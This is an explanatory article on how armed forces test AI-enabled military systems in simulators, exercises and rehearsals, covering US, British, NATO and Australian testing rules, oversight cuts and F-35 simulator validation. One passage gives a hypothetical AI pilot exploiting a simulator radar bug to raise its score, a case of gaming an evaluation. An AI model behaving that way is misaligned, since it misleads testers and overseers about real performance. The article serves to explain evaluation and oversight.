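# Testing military AI in simulators, exercises and mission rehearsals before fielding

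## What counts as simulation when an AI system is tested?

Armed forces have long trained people in simulators and field exercises. They now use the same settings to develop AI-enabled systems and to judge whether they work as intended and are safe to use in operations. An AI-enabled system is a weapon, vehicle or software tool that depends on artificial intelligence for some of its functions. *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter of a US National Academies study for the US Air Force, gives military examples including software that finds targets in sensor data, tools that plan flight routes, and autonomous weapons. Developers train a model on data, install it in a system where it processes new data, and retrain it when it does not perform as expected.

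Suppose a small reconnaissance drone has software that searches the camera's video for enemy vehicles and recommends targets to an operator on the ground, who accepts or rejects each one. Before fielding the drone (giving it to units for operational use), an armed force puts it through two kinds of test. A developmental test, done while engineers are still building the system, checks it against its technical specification, such as a contract requirement that the software find nine out of ten trucks at two kilometres. An operational test checks whether typical users can accomplish their mission with the system under realistic conditions. For example, an ordinary drone team might have to find a supply column and report it in time for someone to act.

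The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that the US Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in separate developmental and operational phases (DAF is the Department of the Air Force). An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers. One that passes moves on to operational testing, after which it is either cleared for fielding or sent back to developmental testing. The committee judged that this sequence had worked well for most weapons over 70 years but fails for AI, because a fielded model is certain to meet conditions that its training data lacked. Developers therefore have to keep retraining it, and somebody must evaluate each new version. If technicians retrain a drone's software on snow-covered vehicles a month after fielding, units receive a model that no operational tester has seen.

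Mission rehearsal is practice of a particular planned operation, with its terrain, forces and rules, before a force carries it out. It can be very simple. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Distributed Interactive Simulation of Combat* (1995), written for the US Congress, describes an American tank battalion commander who prepared for the 1991 Gulf War by moving model vehicles around on Saudi sand with his staff. His aim was to get one unit ready for one operation, whereas a test is supposed to support a claim about how a system will perform in future operations.

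### Why armed forces simulate

The most obvious reason to use simulators is cost. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that in the mid-1990s the US Air Force was buying F-16 simulators for $650,000 each that cost $10,000 a year to maintain. They had a narrow field of view and a cockpit that did not move. The Air Force still concluded that they could meet all but a few critical training tasks, including close dogfights between groups of aircraft.

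Safety is another reason to simulate. Two units cannot practise fighting each other with live ammunition, so the US Army fits rifles with eye-safe lasers and soldiers with sensors that register a hit. Testing AI in a simulator also prevents harm from the software's own errors. If a drone mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher there, nobody is hurt.

Some events are too rare to wait for, and others, such as a war against a new enemy with new equipment, have never happened. The National Academies point out that simulation is the only way for developers to gather data on events that have not yet occurred.

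Simulation also lets testers replay a situation, such as an ambush, with only the light or the software version changed, and attribute any difference in the result to that change. This is harder on a training range, where the wind shifts and the soldiers playing the enemy remember the previous run. *Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation* (Holland, Whitaker and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 manual from the Pentagon's operational test office that lists replicating specific test scenarios among the uses of simulation for AI-enabled systems.

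Secrecy also matters, because others can watch field exercises. Large exercises abroad serve diplomatic purposes, which generally require them to be seen. A force can run the trial indoors if it would rather not show a rival how its drone searches or what fools it.

### One drone, three kinds of simulation

Military planners sort simulations by whether the people are real and whether the equipment is real. The Department of Defense's glossary of modelling terms (1998) defined live simulation as real people operating real systems, virtual simulation as real people operating simulated systems, and constructive simulation as simulated people operating simulated systems. Practitioners abbreviate the three categories as LVC.

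In a live test, a soldier at a real ground station operates the real drone over a training range while other soldiers drive trucks below and play the enemy. Dust and haze obscure the picture, and the radio link drops out at bad moments. All of this is useful to testers, but the team can fly only a limited number of sorties a week and can't choose the weather.

In a virtual test, the same soldier sits at a mock-up of the station and watches computer-generated video. Testers can hide vehicles under simulated trees. They can also deliberately give the soldier a wrong recommendation to see whether he or she rejects it, with no risk to anyone on the ground.

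In a constructive test, a modelled drone flies over modelled terrain, and a rule replaces the human operator, for example by accepting any recommendation that the software rates above 80 per cent. Analysts choose the inputs, but no person affects the outcome once the run begins. The computer can run faster than real time and complete thousands of missions overnight. The rule is the weak point, because whether a tired operator would approve a false target depends entirely on what an analyst wrote. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that models of human behaviour in combat need many simplifying assumptions, often without any scientific justification.

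The AI can be the same in all three. Loper and Sitterle (2023) argue in *Evolving LVC to Include Evaluation of Human-AI Teaming Dynamics* that testers have little reason to build a cruder imitation of software when they can run a copy of it. In a simulated test of the drone, then, the real program makes the recommendations, and the video fed into it is artificial. How closely that video must match a real camera's is a question of simulator accuracy, which has its own methods.

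Actual trials rarely fit a single category. The Department of Defense conceded that there is "no clear division between these categories". The laser-equipped rifle is a real weapon that fires a simulated bullet. SIMNET, an American network of tank simulators that began in 1983, put real crews in mock-up tanks and surrounded them with largely computer-run forces. Miller (2015), who managed much of SIMNET's software development, writes in *SIMNET and Beyond* that four experienced controllers could direct a Soviet regiment of about 120 tanks and 330 other armoured vehicles. Anyone assessing a "virtual" test of an AI-enabled system needs a list of which parts were real, because the label doesn't provide that information.

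### Everything except combat

The classification came from military training. In 1991 Paul Gorman, a retired US Army general, argued in a paper presented to the Society for Computer Simulation that most such training would benefit from three forms of simulation, "Constructive, Virtual and Subsistent", and ideally from all three working together. Loper and Sitterle, who quote the paper, write that "subsistent" later became "live".

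Gorman then sat on a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The task force's 1993 report, *Impact of Advanced Distributed Simulation on Readiness, Training and Prototyping*, adopted the three forms under the heading "Everything is simulation except combat". Scientists and engineers usually use "simulation" to mean a way of examining a problem. The task force noted that the military uses the word more broadly, for any way of anticipating the problems of combat, whether to train people or to evaluate equipment. It therefore counted large field exercises and hardware prototypes as simulation.

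On this view, a trial with a real drone, real soldiers and real terrain is still a simulation, because the enemy is pretending and nobody expects to die. The task force added that military leaders know no simulation adequately portrays the stress and chaos of war. Moving a test from the laboratory to the field removes some of the artificial conditions, but the test still doesn't adequately reproduce that stress and chaos.

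Two yes-or-no questions give four combinations, and the scheme names three of them.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| **Real equipment** | Live | (no official name) |
| **Simulated equipment** | Virtual | Constructive |

Loper and Sitterle say the cell for simulated people operating real equipment was left blank because nobody had an example of it in 1991. By 1995 the Pentagon had acknowledged, in a passage reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, that the scheme left out "simulated people working real equipment (e.g., smart vehicles)", and it repeated this in its 1998 glossary. Holland and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the cell still has no official name, though some people call it "Autonomy".

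An AI program flying a real aircraft belongs there, and so would the drone if it flew and chose targets without an operator. The AlphaDogfight Trials, which both papers give as an example, do not belong there. In this contest, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, an AI program beat an experienced Air Force pilot. The program flew a simulated F-16 and the pilot sat in a virtual-reality simulator, so both aircraft existed only in software. By the scheme's definitions, the pilot's side of the fight was virtual and the program's side was constructive. The mistake matters because a real aircraft may not behave as the simulator's equations dictate.

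"Simulated people" is an awkward name for an AI pilot. In a constructive run, the rule that replaces the drone operator is a model of a person, and a good one behaves as the person would. An AI pilot under test is the actual system that the force means to field. It has to do the job well and safely, but it doesn't have to behave like a human. Loper and Sitterle would address this by giving AI its own dimension in the classification.

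### Training the AI, training its users, evaluating either

The Defense Science Board wanted the same core technology to be used for training, drafting requirements and developing prototypes. The idea predated its report. Miller recalls briefing James Ambrose, the Under Secretary of the Army, on SIMNET in 1985. Ambrose promised to find the money for what looked like a training device because, he said, it would change how the Army bought weapons. Sharing simulators saves a good deal of money, but it also makes it easy to mistake one use of a simulator for another.

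When developers train an AI in a simulator, each run is meant to change the software. They want many runs, weighted towards hard cases. Loper and Sitterle report that in 2016 the self-driving car company Waymo drove 3 million miles on public roads and 2.5 billion in simulation, more than 800 simulated miles for each real one. Waymo did this partly to concentrate on difficult encounters instead of uneventful driving. A rising score during such training shows that the software is getting better at its training material. According to the National Academies, those measurements are valid for operations only if the training data represent the conditions of use.

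A simulator that trains operators can leave out anything that does not help them learn. SIMNET's designers called this selective fidelity. Miller explains that their simulated tank had no working bilge-pump switch because the switch added nothing to the tactics they were teaching. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that they also added overtones from a tiger's growl to the sound of the main gun, to give crews a rush of adrenaline. That may work very well for training a nervous young gunner, but an AI that learned to recognise gunfire from the same recording would learn a sound that no real gun makes.

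Unlike in training, nothing should change during an evaluation, because the result describes one version of the software, used by people with a certain amount of practice, under conditions the testers chose. Systems that keep learning in use are therefore hard to evaluate, since they change during the test. An evaluation of the drone and its operator together has to keep both constant, and it should use operators who have already learned the equipment, or it will mostly measure their unfamiliarity with it.

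### Why the test scenarios must be new

Suppose the drone's developers train its software on 500 simulated villages whose builder tended to park enemy trucks in the shade. The software may learn to look for shade. If the developers test it on the same villages, it will score very well, but the score won't show whether it can find a truck in the sun. People can make the same mistake. Critics of the early networked simulators spoke of "negative learning", in which trainees came to rely on quirks of the simulation that would mislead them in combat.

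Computer-vision researchers have faced this problem too. The organisers of the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs, withheld the correct answers for the test images and had entrants submit their results to a server for scoring. The military counterpart is a bank of scenarios that testers keep hidden from developers.

A bank of test scenarios becomes less useful once developers learn which ones the drone failed and retrain it on them, because those scenarios are then training material. Their one remaining use is to check whether the drone has lost an ability it used to have. The National Academies want a retrained model evaluated under both the earlier and the newly observed conditions. Testing whether the drone copes with unfamiliar ground requires terrain it has not encountered before.

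New scenarios do not fix every fault, either. If the simulator draws all its trucks with edges that are slightly too sharp, new villages will contain the same trucks, and the software's score will stay high. Testers can discover this fault only with evidence from outside the simulator.

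## What do the rules require before fielding, and who checks?

Testers can keep a bank of scenarios hidden from developers only if someone has the authority to insist on it. In the United States, that authority comes from a Pentagon manual of December 2024. The manual is one of several layers of rules, some of which officials can set aside more easily than others. Congress writes statutes, which the Department of Defense can waive only where they allow it. The department, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, writes directives, instructions and manuals. These bind its staff, but its leaders can amend or suspend them. Guidebooks and advisory memos have the least force, and a programme office can often depart from them without permission.

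The statutory testing requirements mainly cover large programmes. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code, a major weapon programme can't move beyond a small first production run until it has completed operational testing. An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count. The same title establishes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a presidential appointee outside the army, navy and air force. The director's office approves the test plans for these programmes and reports the results to Congress. A small reconnaissance drone would normally cost too little to qualify as a major programme, so the department's own rules matter more for systems of that size.

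### Weapons that select their own targets

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic developmental and operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts, and that it will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no numerical pass mark, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

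Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as a supervised system that shoots down missiles heading for a base or a crewed ship. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review.

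The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the reconnaissance drone described earlier. If engineers fitted a warhead and an operator still chose each target, the drone would need testing but no senior review. If the software could choose and attack targets by itself, senior officials would normally have to approve it twice.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or intended environment differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Somebody has to decide whether retraining a model, for example on snow-covered vehicles, changes the weapon that much, and the policy offers no measure for deciding.

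Critics have questioned how much the directive constrains anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force without defining them or specifying who decides. The 2023 revision also replaced "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the only reason for the change was the department's style guide. According to Breaking Defense, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the first version, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the directive's senior review.

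What counts as a weapon may matter more than how the rules are worded. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The question is pressing because US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If practice moves towards monitoring, operational testers will need to find out whether a person watching machine decisions can stop a bad one in time.

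### The test set that developers never see

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers more systems than the directive. It applies to operational testing of AI-enabled systems whether or not they carry weapons, so it would cover the reconnaissance drone. Its most specific rules are about data, which it divides into four sets.

Developers use a training set to build the model and a validation set to tune it. They share a third set, the test set, with the testers so that both measure the model in the same way. Developers never receive the fourth set, the independent test set, which must share no items with the other three. It must represent the conditions of use, account for faulty inputs, and include examples both similar to and unlike those in the training data.

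For the drone, developers might hold 500 simulated villages in the first three sets. A separate team would prepare an independent set with other terrain, trucks parked in the sun, and perhaps some frames corrupted by a failing camera. Under the manual, the programme manager sets up a "trusted agent", working with the test organisations, to help build and maintain the test data. Developers can't see the independent set, but testers are entitled to see the training data, since they can't judge whether their own examples are new without knowing what the model was trained on.

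The rule prevents a system from scoring well because it was tested on its training data. But the independent test set may contain real data, synthetic data or both, so scores can still be misleading. A new image from the simulator used in training would not duplicate any training image, but it might have the same overly sharp truck edges, and a system that relies on those edges could still score well. Testers are supposed to measure how closely their data match the operational environment. This should reveal the problem if they have real footage for comparison, but they may have very little for a war that has not happened.

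According to the manual, the independent set should also grow over time. New items would help replace scenarios that developers have learned about from reported failures.

### Simulators and operators in the manual

The manual treats live, virtual and constructive (LVC) simulation as a complement to live data. Testers may rely on it only after verification, validation and accreditation, the process of checking a simulator and formally approving it for a stated use. The manual also directs testers to connect the live system to virtual and constructive simulations so that they can safely explore how the system fails.

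The manual describes an LVC environment that developers, testers and trainers all use over the life of a system. This sharing could weaken the rule on hidden data, because software trained in the environment can pick up the simulator's quirks even if its developers never see a test scenario. Independent testers would need some live trials, or a differently built simulator, to check whether the software can do the task without relying on those quirks.

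The manual also requires operational testers to assess how well the human-machine team works, and the overall test strategy must include a plan for doing so. For the drone, they would examine whether the operator can predict and interpret what the software does, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for. They would also check whether the operator notices unexpected behaviour and reacts before it spoils the mission. An accurate detector could therefore still do badly if its operators accepted false targets or took too long to reject them.

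The instructions give little detail on method and don't set a number of operators, a minimum amount of prior training or an acceptable rate of mistaken approvals. The list of measures also uses "workload" loosely, describing it as how much work "the system can handle", whereas human-factors researchers normally use the word for the demands on a person. Elsewhere, the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. Two test agencies could both comply with these provisions and run studies of very different quality.

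### What the manual leaves out

The department is concentrating for now on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, for instance to detect trucks. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The department intends to add them when test procedures mature. Until then, the manual excludes systems such as an AI pilot that learned to fight through millions of simulated dogfights, or a language model that drafts plans for a headquarters.

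Statutes and the department's general test instructions still apply to the excluded systems, and Directive 3000.09 still covers an AI pilot that controls weapons. But testers lack a procedure written for the technology. The drafters evidently anticipated the problem, because the manual lists "hallucinations", a familiar fault of generative models, among the things test plans should consider. Language models raise distinct difficulties, partly because users can ask them almost anything.

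The manual's requirements for the period after fielding are more ambitious. Programme managers have to say in advance what would trigger new testing, and test organisations have to support ways of detecting changes in the incoming data and returning to an earlier version of the software if performance falls. These requirements match the National Academies' argument that AI needs continuing evaluation, and they mean that the work continues for as long as the system is in use.

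### Are both documents still in force?

There is modest evidence that the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 remains in force in December 2026, but nobody outside the Pentagon can be fully confident of that. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still dated the directive to 25 January 2023 and showed no amendment. President Trump had ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June, which set a deadline of 3 September. In July, Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite. Press coverage since the deadline has not revealed a new version, though the department could have issued a restricted revision.

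The manual's status is less clear. Its original text was still circulating in April 2025, but the August list covers directives and does not settle the question. Since then the department has cut the office that issued the manual by about half.

### British, NATO and Australian rules

The British counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Part 1 of a Joint Service Publication (JSP) normally contains directions that defence staff must follow, and Part 2 contains guidance on how to follow them. Part 1 of JSP 936 requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, assess each project's ethical risks and assure its quality, safety and security throughout its life. The publication covers AI across defence, not just weapons. Like the American manual, it is internal policy, so ministers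 can change it without a vote in Parliament.

Britain's JSP 936 concentrates on who must own a risk and show that it is under control. The American manual is more prescriptive about how testers should handle data. Britain publishes much less than the United States about the results of operational tests on individual systems, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well JSP 936 works.

NATO's published commitments are more general. Its 2021 AI strategy contains six principles of responsible use, and the one on reliability commits members to testing applications within well-defined uses throughout their life cycles. The 2024 revision adds a plan for an alliance-wide AI testing system that draws on a network of test centres. These commitments are political, and NATO has no inspector who can stop a member from fielding a drone. Each country applies the principles through its own procedures.

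*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan, Scholz and colleagues, 2021), Australia's best-known document, is openly advisory. It offers project teams a checklist, a risk matrix and a template for a legal and ethical assurance plan. The defence science organisation that published it noted that it did not represent the government's views. In a 2019 paper for talks at the United Nations, Australia described its system of control over autonomous weapons, whose stages include testing and acceptance into service. That paper explains existing practice and creates no new duty.

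Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that are party to it, including Australia and Britain, to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews the legality of weapons under its own policy. Article 36 does not prescribe any test, but a lawyer can hardly judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians without evidence of how it behaves.

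| Rule | Legal force | Provision on testing |
|---|---|---|
| US Code, Title 10, section 4171 | Statute, for major programmes | Operational test before full production; simulation alone is not enough |
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Binding internal policy, for weapons | Realistic tests; senior approval for most autonomous weapons |
| Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 | Binding internal policy, with AI types excluded | Hidden data; evaluation of the human-machine team |
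| UK JSP 936, Part 1 | Binding internal policy | Risk assessment and assurance throughout the system's life |
| NATO AI principles | Political commitment | Testing within defined uses, through national or NATO procedures |
| Australian *Method for Ethical AI* | Advice | Tools for planning legal and ethical assurance |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Treaty, binding on its parties | Legal review of new weapons; no test method |

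### Who checks?

Each American service has an operational test agency that plans and runs the tests and is separate from the office that buys the equipment. DOT&E supervises from outside the services. It keeps a list of programmes that need its oversight, approves their operational test plans and writes its own assessments. For programmes on that list, it also decides whether to allow exceptions to Manual 5000.101.

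On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to about 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The order kept the services' test agencies, and so the tests themselves, but it left fewer people outside the services who could question how those tests were designed and what the results meant.

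A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list in 2025. That is nearly four programmes for each remaining member of staff, including administrators. Officers who assess individual weapons told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They feared that troops would receive weapons with operational shortfalls that nobody had documented. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

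These officers have an interest in the size of their office, and GAO's published summary does not identify a defective weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. But such a case would be hard to find so soon, especially if fewer people were looking. For AI, losing expertise may matter more than losing staff numbers. A specialist in ship survivability might review a test plan for a drone's vision software and not notice that the supposedly independent test images came from the developer's simulator.

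The test office's staff also told GAO they worried that services could use the "middle tier" of acquisition to avoid some operational and live-fire testing. The middle tier is a faster route for prototypes and equipment that a service can field within about five years. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it needs to explicitly require oversight of these programmes. Congress's decision will directly affect developers of AI-enabled systems, who have good reasons to prefer fast routes.

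A separate GAO review covered the Pentagon's responsible-AI policies, which rest largely on a 2021 memo. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its implementation plan were still incomplete by April. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the policy had weak legal standing because it was a memo and not a department instruction.

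### The policies of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo that treats slow adoption as the greater danger. The memo lists testing among the barriers to adoption and sets up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not found in statute. As written, this would mean the board could waive much of Manual 5000.101, including the rule on hidden data. It could not waive the operational test that Congress requires of a major programme. The practical effect depends on how often the board grants waivers and whether it records the risks it accepts.

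The strategy also calls for the newest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems from commercial laboratories, to be available to the department within 30 days of public release. Many of these are generative models, which the manual does not cover because test procedures for them are not mature. The fastest schedule so applies to the systems with the least developed rules for operational testing. This may be tolerable for software that summarises personnel regulations, but a month is very little time to find out how a new model affects a targeting staff under pressure.

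One of the strategy's projects, Ender's Foundry, aims to speed up AI-enabled simulation and shorten the loop between the people who build simulations and those who conduct operations. It could give testers far more scenarios than they have now, but it does not replace an independent test body. The strategy describes it as a way to stay ahead of adversaries and includes no duty to withhold scenarios from developers.

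In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden-era memorandum and ordered agencies to accelerate their use of AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from governance first to speed first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil-liberties group EPIC accused the new memorandum of paying lip service to constitutional rights.

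The memorandum is less one-sided on testing than those readings suggest. It requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI across the national security agencies. It defines robustness to include performance outside a system's intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. The memorandum also does not restore any of the test office's staff.

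### Speed and independence

If enemy drones are attacking a base that has no defence against them, another six months of trials also puts soldiers at risk, and test reports rarely include the harm from delay. Hegseth applied this reasoning in a memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system. Approvers must reuse relevant results from other services and grant interim approvals when testing indicates a low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that Hegseth had issued a corrected version by 10 November.

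Much of this is sensible. If the army has already tested a radar's software thoroughly, the air force gains little by repeating the work for the same use. The memo also permits a new safety review when a material change creates new risk, and under it delivery counts as success only if operators can use the equipment lawfully and safely. AI strengthens the argument in one respect, because developers may release several versions of a model in the time a traditional test takes, so the results may come too late to protect people using the current version.

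The argument for independent testing starts with incentives. A company wants to sell its product, and the programme office that chose it wants to meet a schedule. Even if both are honest, they may prefer a favourable scenario or explain away a failure. An outside tester has less to lose from bad news. Software errors can also spread further than human ones, because every drone in the fleet may carry the same model and mistake the same civilian vehicle for a launcher. Fielding a new defence quickly does not make a base safer if the defence fails against the drones the enemy uses. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be regarded as the same thing as operationally effective AI.

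New organisations may make testers less independent. In September 2026 Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a plan for a command devoted to autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own budget and operational test authority. Combining these jobs would bring testers closer to the people who understand the equipment, and would probably shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it. But the testers would work for the commander who wants the equipment in service, and a smaller DOT&E would check their work.

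The two sides disagree most about how much a force can safely learn after fielding. Early release makes sense when failures do little harm, operators notice them and engineers can quickly restore an earlier version. That may be true of a reconnaissance drone that misses some trucks, but not of a weapon that attacks the wrong people or a planning tool whose errors look plausible. Learning in service also requires someone to keep monitoring the system. GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some at an early stage, and KJZZ reports that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

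## How do testers know a simulator is accurate enough?

No simulator eliminates the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the world. A simulated test is useful only if this gap is small enough for the decision testers are making.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Somebody has to write down what a simulator is for before anyone can approve it. For the reconnaissance drone, the purpose might be to judge whether the software finds trucks up to two kilometres away, in daylight, over farmland in summer. Verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) all refer back to that statement.

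Verification checks whether engineers built the simulator they meant to build. If the specification requires the camera image to blur when the drone turns quickly, a tester turns the simulated drone quickly and checks whether the image blurs. A simulator can pass verification and still be inaccurate, because the specification may describe the real camera incorrectly.

To validate the simulator, testers fly the real drone over real trucks and record its position, the weather, the light and every detection. They then recreate those flights in the simulator, run the same software on the simulated video and compare the results. They should decide in advance how much difference they will tolerate, because a team that is behind schedule may be tempted to accept almost any discrepancy. They should also withhold data from some flights from the engineers who tune the simulator, for the same reason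 that they hide test scenarios from the drone's developers.

Matching totals can mislead too. Suppose the software finds 80 of 100 trucks on the range and 80 of 100 in the simulator. If it missed the trucks in deep shade on the range but the trucks behind dust in the simulator, the scores match by chance, and the simulator will greatly overestimate how well the software finds trucks in a shady forest. Testers need to compare the errors case by case.

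Accreditation is the formal decision to accept the simulator for the stated use, usually with limits attached. Approval for simulating farmland in summer does not cover snow or a new camera. It also does not cover testing whether operators catch the software's mistakes, because nobody has checked that the mock-up ground station presents those mistakes as the real one would. New drone software can also undermine the approval if it relies on image details that the old version ignored.

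### Why a good trainer can be a bad test

A simulator can train people well and still be too inaccurate to evaluate an AI, as SIMNET suggests. That military training simulator used a tiger's growl in its gunfire sounds. Pilots overlook a crudely drawn tree because they know what real trees look like, but a vision model may come to depend on the crude tree's appearance.

Software that learns by trial and error creates a worse problem, because it keeps whatever raises its score. Imagine that a programming mistake makes a simulated radar lose any aircraft that rolls past 90 degrees. A human pilot might never discover this, or might find it odd and report it. An AI pilot that fights millions of simulated battles will probably find it and start rolling whenever a missile approaches. Its survival rate in the simulator will rise, but the trick will fail against a real radar. Ordinary validation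 could easily miss the mistake, because validation flights sample the ways people fly, which don't include this maneuver.

In other respects, an AI needs less from a simulator than a human pilot does. A trainee needs a convincing view from the cockpit, but an AI pilot that receives the positions of other aircraft as numbers does not need scenery. A small error in a missile's simulated range, however, could change which tactics the AI learns. Calling a simulator "high fidelity" is therefore of little use without specifying which parts are accurate.

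### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), which the US military built to complete the operational test of the F-35 fighter, is an unusually well-documented case of validation. Human pilots, not an AI, flew the simulated aircraft from mock-up cockpits at a naval air station in Maryland. But the F-35 depends heavily on software, and the JSE ran a package called "F-35 in a Box", which replicates the exact software in the aircraft's radar and other systems, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*.

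The military needed the JSE because its open-air ranges could not supply a realistic enemy. Smith (2018), in *Joint Simulation Environment*, a Navy briefing, reported that testers could not carry out a significant percentage of the operational test points there. Part of the problem was a shortage of emulators, ground equipment that imitates the signals of modern air-defence radars. DOT&E's 2020 account mentions 16 emulators, 13 of which the programme had to move from Nevada to California for four trials. The remaining test missions required dense, layered defences with the newest enemy systems. DOT&E considered the JSE the only place to evaluate the F-35 adequately, apart from combat against a comparably equipped enemy.

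Engineers validated the simulator in stages, beginning with evidence on its components. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, an article in the 2022 edition of the office's annual report, recorded that the accrediting authority rated 74 per cent of the component packages as likely to pass. By then, the team was checking whether the models interacted correctly. This stage mattered because sound components can still combine badly, and in 2020 testers had struggled with faults that arose only when several models ran together.

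The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) did some of the work of comparing the simulator with real flights. GTRI describes checking simulated data against flight-test data, both for individual F-35 systems and for sensor fusion, in which the aircraft merges data from several sensors into one picture. The flight data were noisier than the simulator's, so analysts had to separate measurement noise from simulator errors.

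Live data also came from Open-Air Battle Shaping, a system of instruments that determines in real time whether a simulated shot would have hit and removes the "killed" aircraft from the fight. Schmidt (2024), then the Pentagon's test director, told Congress that data from these instruments were essential to validating the JSE. DOT&E had warned in 2020 that without open-air data the simulator could mislead the people buying the aircraft, the troops using it and Congress. However, the instruments' poor performance contributed to invalid trials during later F-35 tests in 2022, and the team had to reschedule those trials.

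Testers needed the JSE because they had no live data on flights through dense modern defences, which also made those missions the hardest part of the simulator to validate. They could compare simulated flights with real ones flown against a handful of radar emulators. For the missions through dense defences, they had to infer that models which behaved correctly alone and in small groups would also behave correctly in a large battle. The inference may well be sound, but nobody can check it directly in peacetime.

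### Six years late

The programme originally expected to have the JSE working by the end of 2017. GAO reported that in August 2020 the programme office found that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities and ruled out further testing until engineers fixed it. The 2021 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* still gave no official date for the trials. Contract problems, pandemic travel restrictions and disputes over software licences added to the delay.

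In late 2022 the operational test team proposed an approach that AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency, calls non-traditional. Members of the team joined the people validating the simulator and took over management of the JSE programme. AFOTEC says this sped up accreditation, which was granted "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. The team finished its trials on 21 September.

The 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* lists 64 simulator trials: 11 of defence against enemy aircraft, 22 of defence against cruise missiles and 31 that combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. Testers had already flown 89 mission trials in the open air, so 42 per cent of the trials took place in the simulator.

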